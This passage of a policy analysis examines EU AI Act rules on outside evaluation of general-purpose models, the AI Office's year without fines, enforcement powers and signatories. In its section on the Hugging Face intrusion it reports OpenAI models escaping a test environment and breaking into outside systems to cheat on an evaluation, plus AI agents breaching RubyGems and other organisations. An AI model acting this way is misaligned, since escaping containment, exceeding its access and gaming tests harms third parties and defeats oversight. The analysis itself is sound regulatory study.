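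After release, the developer gives other evaluators access under Measure 3.5. If one of them finds a way around the safeguards and reports it on 9 March, the developer can normally delay publication until 20 April at the latest. If the flagship is still among the developer's most capable models, the developer must update the Model Report by early September. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities and behavior have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

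Now suppose the same developer releases a smaller, cheaper model in May 2026. Its training took more than 10^25 operations, so the developer treats it as a model with systemic risk, but it scores no higher than the flagship on any relevant benchmark. The flagship has been through the full assessment and can serve as the reference model. The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks, look for other differences between the two models and justify the comparison in a Model Report. It doesn't have to issue a public call or use outside evaluators, before or after release. The remaining work has no recommended length, and a developer with its benchmarks ready might finish in days.

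The result changes if the developer has trained the smaller model especially for programming and it beats the flagship at finding security flaws in software. If that gain materially increases the risk of cyberattacks, the developer needs outside evaluators for that risk and needs time to find and brief them. The developer can still use the exemption for the risks of biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation if the model passes the three checks for each risk.

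### How the clause changed between drafts

The requirement began as a loose principle in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which the same group of independent experts presented that November. Under Measure 17, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The draft named the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as possible testers. It also provided for independent testing after release, with assurances that developers would not retaliate against legitimate research. It set no number of days for testing before or after release.

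The experts were unsure about the details and asked when outside assessment would be "counterproductive or unnecessary", who would count as an appropriate evaluator, and how the Code could allow for the immaturity of the industry. A recital already contained the idea behind the exemption for similarly safe models, that there is less need for comprehensive measures where a new model's capabilities match those of models already in safe use.

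The second draft, published in December 2024, would have required developers to give outside evaluators, on request, sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned two-page paper, argued that this went far beyond current norms, under which developers gave selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It recommended that the Code recognise other methods used after a model's release, such as outside research and rewards for people who report flaws.

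Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, lists the paper among its submissions in the German parliament's lobby register, under the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*. According to the entry, the company sent the paper to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025 and sent the ministry a five-page paper on the third draft on 8 April.

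By then the argument had moved to whether outside evaluation should be compulsory. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was open for comments until 30 March. Its Measure II.11.1 covered outside assessment before release, and Measure II.11.2 covered it afterwards. In its April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked for both to become optional. It proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment before release only if a model posed risks beyond those of existing models, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them itself, and it could find qualified assessors.

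Microsoft argued that the Act requires evaluation without prescribing a method, and that recital 114 lets providers choose between internal and external testing. This is right about the Act, but it doesn't settle what a voluntary code may contain, since a company that disliked the commitment could decline to sign. Microsoft also objected on practical grounds that the science of evaluation was young, that there were few expert assessors, and that nobody had established criteria for judging whether their tests were valid. A compulsory test by a weak evaluator could use up money and staff time without making a model safer. The Commission partly agreed, acknowledging in its guidelines that the field was still developing.

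Civil society groups wanted a stricter rule but disagreed about how strict the third draft was. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) complained that the draft left developers "significant space" to avoid outside assessment by pointing to their internal expertise or to similarly safe models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the draft made it harder than before for developers to exempt themselves, though the two groups may have been comparing it with different earlier versions. Küsters wrote in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, a paper for the Centre for European Policy, that the role of external evaluations was still unclear. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, also lobbied in Germany. It stated in the same lobby register that the Code should require testing by qualified and independent third parties.

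The final text of July 2025 kept outside evaluation as a requirement, so Microsoft lost on the main point. But two of Microsoft's three conditions closely resemble the exemptions, since a developer needs no outside evaluator if its model adds no material risk or if it cannot find anyone qualified. This doesn't show that Microsoft's paper led to the exemptions, because WITNESS was already objecting to the one for similarly safe models in its comments on the third draft, and the experts had themselves raised the shortage of evaluators in November 2024.

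The final Code also gives developers somewhat more flexibility on access than the second draft did. It requires "adequate" rather than "non-restrictive" access and no longer names the AI Office as a possible tester. Microsoft had objected to detailed qualifications for testers, such as a PhD. The final text describes these as "indicative" and accepts equivalent experience.

Appendix 3.5 does not include Microsoft's remaining condition, that the developer must lack the expertise to assess the risks itself. That condition would have let the largest developers exempt themselves from outside testing by pointing to the size and skill of their own safety teams. Appendix 4.5 does keep a similar condition, so a developer that trusts its own experts can skip outside security reviews, but it cannot skip outside tests of its models for that reason.

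## How the AI Office supervised developers in the year without fines

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the AI Office could ask a developer for almost anything but could not force it to answer. The Office relied on documents that developers submitted and on conversations about those documents.

The European Commission described that work in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a three-paragraph answer on its help site for the Act. The Commission wrote that the Office had received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. It gave no figures for notifications, reports or meetings, and named no companies.

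### What developers had to send

Providers submit their documents through EU SEND, a secure European Commission platform. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list what to submit there, including both items the law requires and items that only signatories owe. One of the signatory-only items is the Safety and Security Framework, which describes how a signatory assesses and limits systemic risks across its models. The Model Report covers a particular model.

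| What the Office could expect | From whom | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model with systemic risk | Every provider of such a model | The Act, Article 52 |
| Reports of serious incidents | Every provider of such a model | The Act, Article 55 |
| Framework | Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter | The Code, Measure 1.4 |
| Model Report | Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter | The Code, Measure 7.7 |
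| Report on other means of compliance | Providers that had not signed | The Act requires them to show other adequate means; the Commission's guidelines turn this into a report |
| Technical compliance dialogues | Any provider willing to talk | The Commission's expectation that providers would "informally collaborate" |

The Office learned from a notification that a powerful model existed or was on its way, but little about whether the model was safe. Most of what it could learn about a developer's safety work therefore came through the Code or, for a company that had not signed the Code, through the substitute report.

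The Office could not yet demand the technical documentation that providers had to keep. Article 53 requires providers to cooperate "as necessary" with the Commission when it exercises its powers, so a company that refused all contact might have breached the Act. But most of those powers did not yet apply, so officials could require little from providers.

### Technical compliance dialogues

The AI Office talks with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks, and calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues." The Commission called them "a first tool of choice" for checking compliance and answering providers' questions.

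In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) encouraged developers to cooperate informally with the AI Office while a model was still in training, so that problems could come up before release. It expected developers of models with systemic risk to report to the Office without waiting for a request, whether or not they had signed the Code. The Office could tell a company that its risk assessment was weak, but it could not delay the release. The company's main legal reason to listen was that the Office could impose fines from August 2026.

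The limits of this approach became clear in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Its developer, the American company Anthropic, had signed the Code but did not offer the model in the EU. On 17 April, Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) reported that, according to Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, Anthropic's commitment to the Code included "an obligation to assess and mitigate risks", even from a service that might never reach Europe.

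This was a broad reading. The Act's duties concern models that a company places on the EU market, and the European Commission itself wrote in its questions and answers on the Code that the Code "does not impose obligations". Still, the Commission could appeal to the signature when it had little basis in the Act.

In May, Regnier counted "four or five meetings" with Anthropic, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, confirmed to members of the European Parliament on 6 May that the talks had not given officials access to Mythos, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. She also told them that the Office's analysis of the model had found significant capabilities. The Office could evidently form a view without running its own tests, though it presumably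 had to rely on what Anthropic and others disclosed.

That same month OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model with similar abilities. Its representative presented this as help in defending European institutions and infrastructure, and the EU's interest in Mythos was partly defensive too. Although this makes the episode an imperfect test of supervision under the Act, it does show that access depended on the company. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed this in a parliamentary reply. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* that, according to her reply, requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory" once the powers took effect in August.

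The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA does not enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos before the Commission's powers began.

### Two versions of the promise of leniency

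The Commission's promise of patience to signatories exists in two versions that don't match.

In its general questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission wrote that if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office "will not consider them to have broken their commitments" and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". In separate questions and answers on signing the Code, it wrote that the Office "will not necessarily consider" such signatories to have broken their commitments, and left out the assurance about the Act. In both, the Commission said the Office would treat these signatories as acting in good faith and help them catch up.

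The cautious version is almost certainly the later one. The Commission wrote the generous version before it had published its guidelines or explained how to sign, so that text dates from between 10 July 2025, when it published the Code, and 18 July, when it published the guidelines. In the cautious version, the Commission explains how to sign and asks existing providers to do so before 1 August. It also repeats, almost word for word, the guidelines' wording on companies that do not sign, so it probably wrote this version after 18 July.

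However, the Commission never withdrew the generous version. It last updated the page that carries it on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the fines began. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Bristows, appeared after the guidelines; it gave clients the generous wording and described the arrangement as "an informal grace period".

The difference had no practical effect for most of the year, because the Commission could not punish anybody. It could matter afterwards, if the Commission reviewed a signatory that had made no real effort. The company could argue under the generous version that the Commission had already excused the lapse, under the Act as well as the Code, whereas under the cautious version the Commission could still call it a broken commitment.

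A company would probably struggle to win with this argument in court. EU case law protects a company that relied on an authority's assurance only if the assurance was precise, unconditional and consistent, and these two assurances were not consistent. They also excused a company only for not carrying out commitments "immediately", without specifying how long it could delay, although the Commission did set 2 August 2026 as the end point.

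In the cautious version, the Commission gave cybersecurity as an example of a commitment that takes time, but the promise covered the whole Code, including outside evaluation. A signatory that released a model in autumn 2025 without using independent testers or qualifying for an exemption could describe itself as late rather than in breach. Patience is easier to justify for cybersecurity, because a company may have to rebuild parts of its infrastructure, whereas hiring a testing laboratory takes weeks or months.

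Companies that had not signed the Code got less, with no assurance that the Office would presume good faith. But in the guidelines, the European Commission offered support to every provider and invited those expecting difficulties to tell the Office how and when they would comply. It promised "particular consideration" to developers launching their first model with systemic risk, especially to help them release it on time. It also accepted that providers might not be able to put all their measures in place at once, whether those measures came from the Code or were alternatives to it.

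### Qualified alerts and the missing panel

The Commission had a plan for dangerous models that appeared before its powers took effect. Under Article 90 of the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 23 July 2025 that the Commission would rely on these alerts during the year without fines (*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). The Commission thought the AI Office could act on them from August to assess systemic risks and models' capabilities.

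For ten of the twelve months without fines, there was no panel to send an alert. The European Commission (2025) sought 60 experts, each serving in a personal capacity, in a call that was open until 14 September, six weeks after the gap began. It appointed them on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Mythos came to the Commission's attention while there was still no panel.

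Even with a panel, the plan was legally weak because Article 90 is in Chapter IX, which took effect only in August 2026, along with the Commission's investigative powers. An alert in November 2025, for example, could have drawn the Office's attention to a model, but the Office would still have needed the developer's permission to examine it. The only formal step available was to designate the model as having systemic risk, which the Act allows after an alert or on the Commission's own initiative.

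The Commission had not used that power by May 2026, according to The Parliament Magazine. It could have acted alone, so the missing panel doesn't explain this. Designation would have added little where a developer had already notified its model, since the extra duties would apply anyway.

### Contracts for outside testing

The AI Office also began buying the expertise it would need to test models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the budget at €9,080,000, divided into six lots. Four lots matched the risks for which the Code requires outside evaluators, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. A fifth covered "sociotechnical" risks, meaning harms from how people and institutions use AI. With its own specialists in each area, the Office would be better able to judge the quality of developers' outside tests.

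Bids were due on 25 August 2025, and the money came from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, on the forum LessWrong, lists €1.8 million for the lot on CBRN risks, €2 million for the one on cyberattacks and €1.8 million for the one on loss of control. That leaves about €3.5 million for the other three lots.

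The CBRN contract went to a group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. FAR.AI announced this on 2 February 2026, halfway through the year without fines, in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three more organisations are subcontractors. If the contract is worth what the tender offered, the six organisations share about €600,000 a year for three years.

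The group is to start with workshops to model how an attack might happen and set thresholds for when a risk becomes serious. The results will guide the evaluations. It will also develop testing tools, try to break AI models' safeguards to see how much the models would help an attacker, and brief the Commission regularly. With six months left before August and much of the groundwork still to do, the group probably did more to prepare the Office for August than to help it supervise developers before then. Until August, it could test an unreleased model for the Office only if the developer agreed.

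FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* that the Office had chosen it to develop risk models and evaluations for sociotechnical risks.

The contracts may also help developers with their own outside testing. The Commission had said in its guidelines that the Office would work on a common approach for outside evaluators if necessary. FAR.AI's tasks include standardised reporting procedures for CBRN risks, which could become part of that approach.

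### Meetings and guidance

The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the Code. According to the European Commission, the taskforce helps signatories apply the Code coherently. It held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, sixteen days before the fines began, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

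The meeting dealt partly with "marginal-risk" clauses. A developer may include one in its Framework for cases where a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system and the developer considers making its own model more capable in response. The Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. It also explained how data on how people use a released model can supplement pre-release tests, and what the Copyright chapter requires companies to disclose about their web crawlers (programs that collect text from websites).

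Some detailed guidance arrived only after the year without fines had ended. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of Commitment 8, which deals with who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The analysis includes priorities and a checklist. By the time it was published, signatories had been under that commitment for more than a year, and fines had been possible for almost three months.

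### What the arrangement encouraged

The promise of good faith removed much of the reason to delay signing the Code. The Code has no deadline for signatures, so a cautious company could have waited until the summer of 2026, when its systems were ready, and avoided a year of visible shortcomings. By the last week of July 2025, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral were among the developers that had signed or said they would, according to Bristows. Leniency may have helped persuade them, but the Commission was also offering lighter supervision, and Bristows put more weight on the trouble that companies outside the Code would face.

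There is better evidence of delay. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an official said in March 2026 that the AI Office wanted companies to be more proactive. According to the official, some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had been hesitant to share information, including through the training-data summary that the Act requires. The summary is a useful test because it involves little of the scientific uncertainty of safety testing. The Commission had published a template for it on 24 July 2025, and eight months later some of the companies best able to complete it were still hesitant to do so.

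Some of that hesitation may have been lawful, since models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It's also hard to blame the Office's promise of leniency for much of it, because companies faced no fines that year regardless, but the promise may have made waiting easier to defend. Bertuzzi's report described companies as "preparing for compliance" with rules they did not have to follow immediately, though the rules had been binding for new models since August 2025.

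The dialogues also raise the concern that, when a law asks for "adequate" measures, the first companies to discuss their practices with the regulator can influence what it considers normal. Officials will judge later Model Reports against the ones they have already seen. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as compliance and as safety. For example, providers decide what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as choices. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

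The Code's definition of "best practice", which depends on what the leading providers accept, supports her point. But the Office also influenced developers. At the Taskforce meeting in July, it narrowed a clause that they might have preferred to keep broad. It is hard to tell from outside which influence was stronger, since the Office must keep what companies tell it confidential. The question remained after the fines arrived, because the Commission planned to continue the dialogues after 2 August 2026 and "if anything, intensify" them, and to use its formal powers where talking was not enough.

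## The penalties that followed and their first use

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand what it had requested informally for a year. It first used that power three weeks later, when it sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. By early December, it had apparently not fined any developers, tested any models under its new powers or ordered any off the market.

### From a request to a fine

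A case would normally begin with questions, then move to tests of the model and finally to demands for changes. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as designed to escalate in that order. A company can be fined at any stage, because fines apply to obstructing the case as well as to breaching its original duties.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over technical documentation, Model Reports and other material it needs to check compliance. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. EU competition law is similar in that a company can ignore a "simple request" without penalty, but not a formal decision, and it must not give misleading answers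 to either. The wording of Article 101 of the AI Act looks stricter, since it allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself if the developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. A developer that avoided outside evaluators could therefore have its model tested by experts it did not choose.

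Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments during another structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition cases that end in a settlement without a finding of guilt. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but he told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut down the model and moved to another.

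Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to obstruction, so a provider that tested its model thoroughly but refused the AI Office access to it could in principle be fined as much as one that never tested. Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond.

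### What a fine could cost

The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover above that. Because the €15 million maximum is fixed, it is a larger share of turnover for a smaller company.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If the fine is its only concern, a €5 million programme of outside evaluations pays for itself when it lowers the probability of a maximum fine by at least 5/600, or about 0.83 percentage points.

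| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Fall in probability at which €5 million pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | 33 percentage points |
| €500 million | €15 million | 33 percentage points |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 8.3 percentage points |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 0.83 percentage points |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | 0.06 percentage points |

The last row roughly matches Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose maximum fine Christoph puts at over €9 billion. For a company of that size, removing even a very small risk of the maximum fine would justify the programme, but a company with a turnover of €100 million would need to believe that the programme removed a one-in-three chance of it.

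These figures probably overstate the incentive to hire outsiders. The Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of a breach, so most fines should be well below the maximum. If the €20 billion developer expects a fine of a tenth of the maximum, the break-even figure rises to 8.3 percentage points. Good in-house testing might also remove most of the same risk, so only the extra protection from outsiders offsets their cost.

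The calculation also leaves out lost EU sales, which could exceed any fine. If the developer earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, or €4 billion a year, it would lose €1 billion in sales by withdrawing all its models there for three months.

The prospect of delay can discourage developers from using outside evaluators. If a new model would bring in €1 billion a year in the EU, waiting four weeks for evaluators to finish would delay about €77 million in sales, some fifteen times the cost of the whole programme. The actual loss would be smaller, since customers could keep paying for older models. A developer that involved the evaluators early might not have to delay the release.

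A public finding of negligence by the Commission could damage a developer's reputation and drive customers away, but so could a critical report from an outside evaluator.

### Breaches from before August 2026

In the winter of 2025, the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking the rules. Whether it can now fine a developer for a breach from that period depends largely on whether the breach has ended.

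If a developer should have notified the Commission of a model in August 2025 but did so in November, its breach ended before any penalty was available. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits punishing conduct that was not an offence when it took place, or punishing it more heavily than the law then allowed. The Commission could argue that the duty was already binding and that legislators had published the penalty in 2024, so the company knew what to expect. The company could answer that no penalty yet applied, because the Act delayed both the article on fines and the Commission's powers to investigate. The company seems to have the better argument, though no court has ruled on it.

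The Commission has not claimed a power to fine providers retroactively. Its promise to fine those that were not fully compliant on 2 August 2026 concerns their compliance on that date. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR) likewise says that formal powers back the duties "as of August 2, 2026". It advises providers to work out which of their models already have to comply and to document their reasoning.

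Many of the duties, such as publishing a training-data summary, continue for as long as a model is on the market. A provider that had still not published a summary on 3 August 2026 was therefore in breach that day, as it had been for a year, and the Commission could fine it for the period since 2 August. It is less clear whether the Commission could increase the fine by counting the earlier months towards the length of the breach.

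Testing before release is harder to classify. A signatory that launched a model in October 2025 without outside evaluators, and without qualifying for an exemption, cannot correct that omission now. But it still has a duty to evaluate the model and a commitment under the Code to reassess its most capable models regularly. If it still has no adequate evaluation after August 2026, the Commission can act on that. The Commission can also ask about the original launch, and a false answer would be a new offence, punishable by a fine.

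The Commission may have years to bring such cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, October 2026) describes draft procedural rules that set a five-year time limit for fines. Any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years. If the final rules apply these limits to fines under Article 101, a developer that was still in breach in August 2026 could be fined until at least August 2031.

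### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The case observers most often used to test these powers occurred in July 2026, in the last weeks of the year without fines. Two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, escaped from a closed environment during an internal cybersecurity test. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did this to cheat on the evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

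The risks that signatories must assess include loss of control and cyberattacks, and this incident involved both. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covered it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this leaves a gap, because the duties on testing, security and incident reporting depend on a model being placed on the market, and an unreleased model may never be.

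The Commission takes a wider view, and told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. This reading is most persuasive for a model that eventually goes on sale, because the provider can then be held to the duties for the whole of its development. It is less persuasive for an experimental model that the company never releases. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing.

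The exclusion may matter less for the Hugging Face case than for later ones. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI could hardly describe it as a prototype. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes a criticism by Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. Both accounts could be true if the report followed the post.

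An earlier incident, which OpenAI did not formally report, raises the question of past conduct more directly. In May 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents got into RubyGems, a site that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. The site stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had only been trying to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information. Independent researchers made the incident public in September. A week later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

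If RubyGems was a serious incident, the duty to report it arose during the year without fines but was still unmet after the fines began, so the European Commission could treat the failure to report as a current breach. It would first have to show that the incident was serious enough. The Commission counts serious security breaches and malfunctions that lead to outcomes such as serious harm to people or property, but the threshold remains unclear. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since it reported its most serious known incident but not others.

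The AI Office's strongest remedy is to take a model off the market, but that does little about accidents in testing if the developer is using the model only in its own laboratory. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify which precautions they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

### The first formal requests

Reports give different dates for the first use of the new powers, when the AI Office sent requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to Monday 24 August 2026. This is probably correct, because its author, Mätzler, represents model providers as a lawyer and describes the requests in detail. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week, which fits his date. She posted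 about it on LinkedIn on 29 August, which is sometimes given as the date of the requests, and the Commission confirmed them publicly on 1 September.

Reports differ on how many companies received which questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv gave the same number only for the copyright questions and described the safety questions separately. According to Mätzler, providers of general-purpose models received a questionnaire, and those whose models have systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. The safety questions therefore went to a smaller group within the 30 or so, and the Commission has not published the names.

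Virkkunen listed the safety topics for Euractiv:

- how developers protect models and their physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Two of the four concern work by outsiders. The Act doesn't require outside evaluation, but the AI Office asked about it in its first formal letters, so a developer that had used no outside evaluators would have had to explain why within weeks of the powers taking effect.

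The Commission sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published the required training-data summary or had not answered informal requests. Virkkunen also said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Some companies seem to have avoided a formal letter by cooperating during the year without fines.

Mätzler, whose first heading is "The end of the grace period", infers from the questions that the Office expected companies to have used the year to check whether their models have systemic risk, prepare their documents, appoint a representative and either sign the Code or comply some other way. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but he found them more complicated than the title suggests. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, described them as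 preliminary to a possible formal investigation.

The Commission also opened channels through which other people could send it evidence. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three. Anyone can use the Complaint Tool, but only to report providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as certain chatbots. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. People who work with providers of models or systems can use the Whistleblower Tool. This tool may be the most valuable of the three for outside evaluation, because an employee or contractor would know if a developer had given its testers too little time or ignored their findings.

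The AI Office has since returned to the summer's incidents. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), said the Office sent both companies requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. These topics match those of August, so she may have been describing the same letters rather than a new round.

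On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the Commission's questions to the two companies among the main news. The Commission had apparently announced no formal proceedings against either company by early December, so "investigating" appears to have meant asking questions.

### How credible the threat was

Developers deciding what to spend during the year without fines had to guess how the Commission would act afterwards. In a letter sent before its enforcement powers began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve", arguing that the regime's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous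 AI Tests Regulators*). She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models, and not to neglect biological risks or loss of control just because no visible accident had happened.

The Commission acted quickly under a similar law, the Digital Services Act. The largest online platforms came under it in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Christoph believes these proceedings made platforms take compliance more seriously, although none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. A developer going by that precedent in 2025 would have expected questions soon after August 2026 and a fine much later, if at all.

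Christoph also points out that the officials enforcing the Digital Services Act had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. Published figures for the AI Office's staff vary widely because sources count different groups of people. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the whole Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Stan's figure of 36 and the *New York Times* figure of about 40, cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, probably both refer to the safety team. Touzet estimates that about 35 people work on enforcement, which is close to the size of either team but about half their combined total of 72.

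On 31 July, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, described another 38 people as a new team that would begin monitoring AI companies, but the day before, Soares had described them as posts the Commission had proposed, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's account is more specific about the funding, so the Office probably started enforcement without them. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

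Pressure from the United States gave developers another reason to doubt that large fines would follow. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading developers are American, so any large fine under the AI Act would probably provoke the same response. But the Google fine also showed that the Commission was willing to impose a large fine despite the risk of retaliation.

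Doubts about enforcement persisted after the first requests. Uuk reported in October that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, had complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Uuk had written in September that information requests were a necessary first step but not enough on their own. Benifei thought the AI Office had sufficient legal powers but lacked political backing, resources and technical expertise.

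A staff shortage limits some powers more than others. A small team can send a questionnaire to 30 companies and easily prove that one didn't answer. Testing an advanced model takes specialists and time, and the Commission must show what adequate testing would have been before it can fine a developer for inadequate testing. The threat of fines was therefore most credible for companies that ignored the AI Office altogether, and weaker for those that answered its questions but had done little outside testing.

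## Who signed and what they put in writing

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. The seven companies that signed that chapter agreed to use outside evaluators before release, unless an exemption applied. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise much less in their own public safety documents.

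### The list of signatories

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. A year later, just before fines could begin, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories plus xAI. It gave no reason for the lower number. Companies can withdraw at any time, and the Commission may also have removed some names itself. The six large developers were all still on the list on 9 September 2026, and Meta had not joined them.

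Many of the other signatories are smaller companies, such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Pleias. Only a few developers have models with systemic risk, so the commitment to outside evaluation requires nothing of many signatories unless they build a much larger model.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic signed

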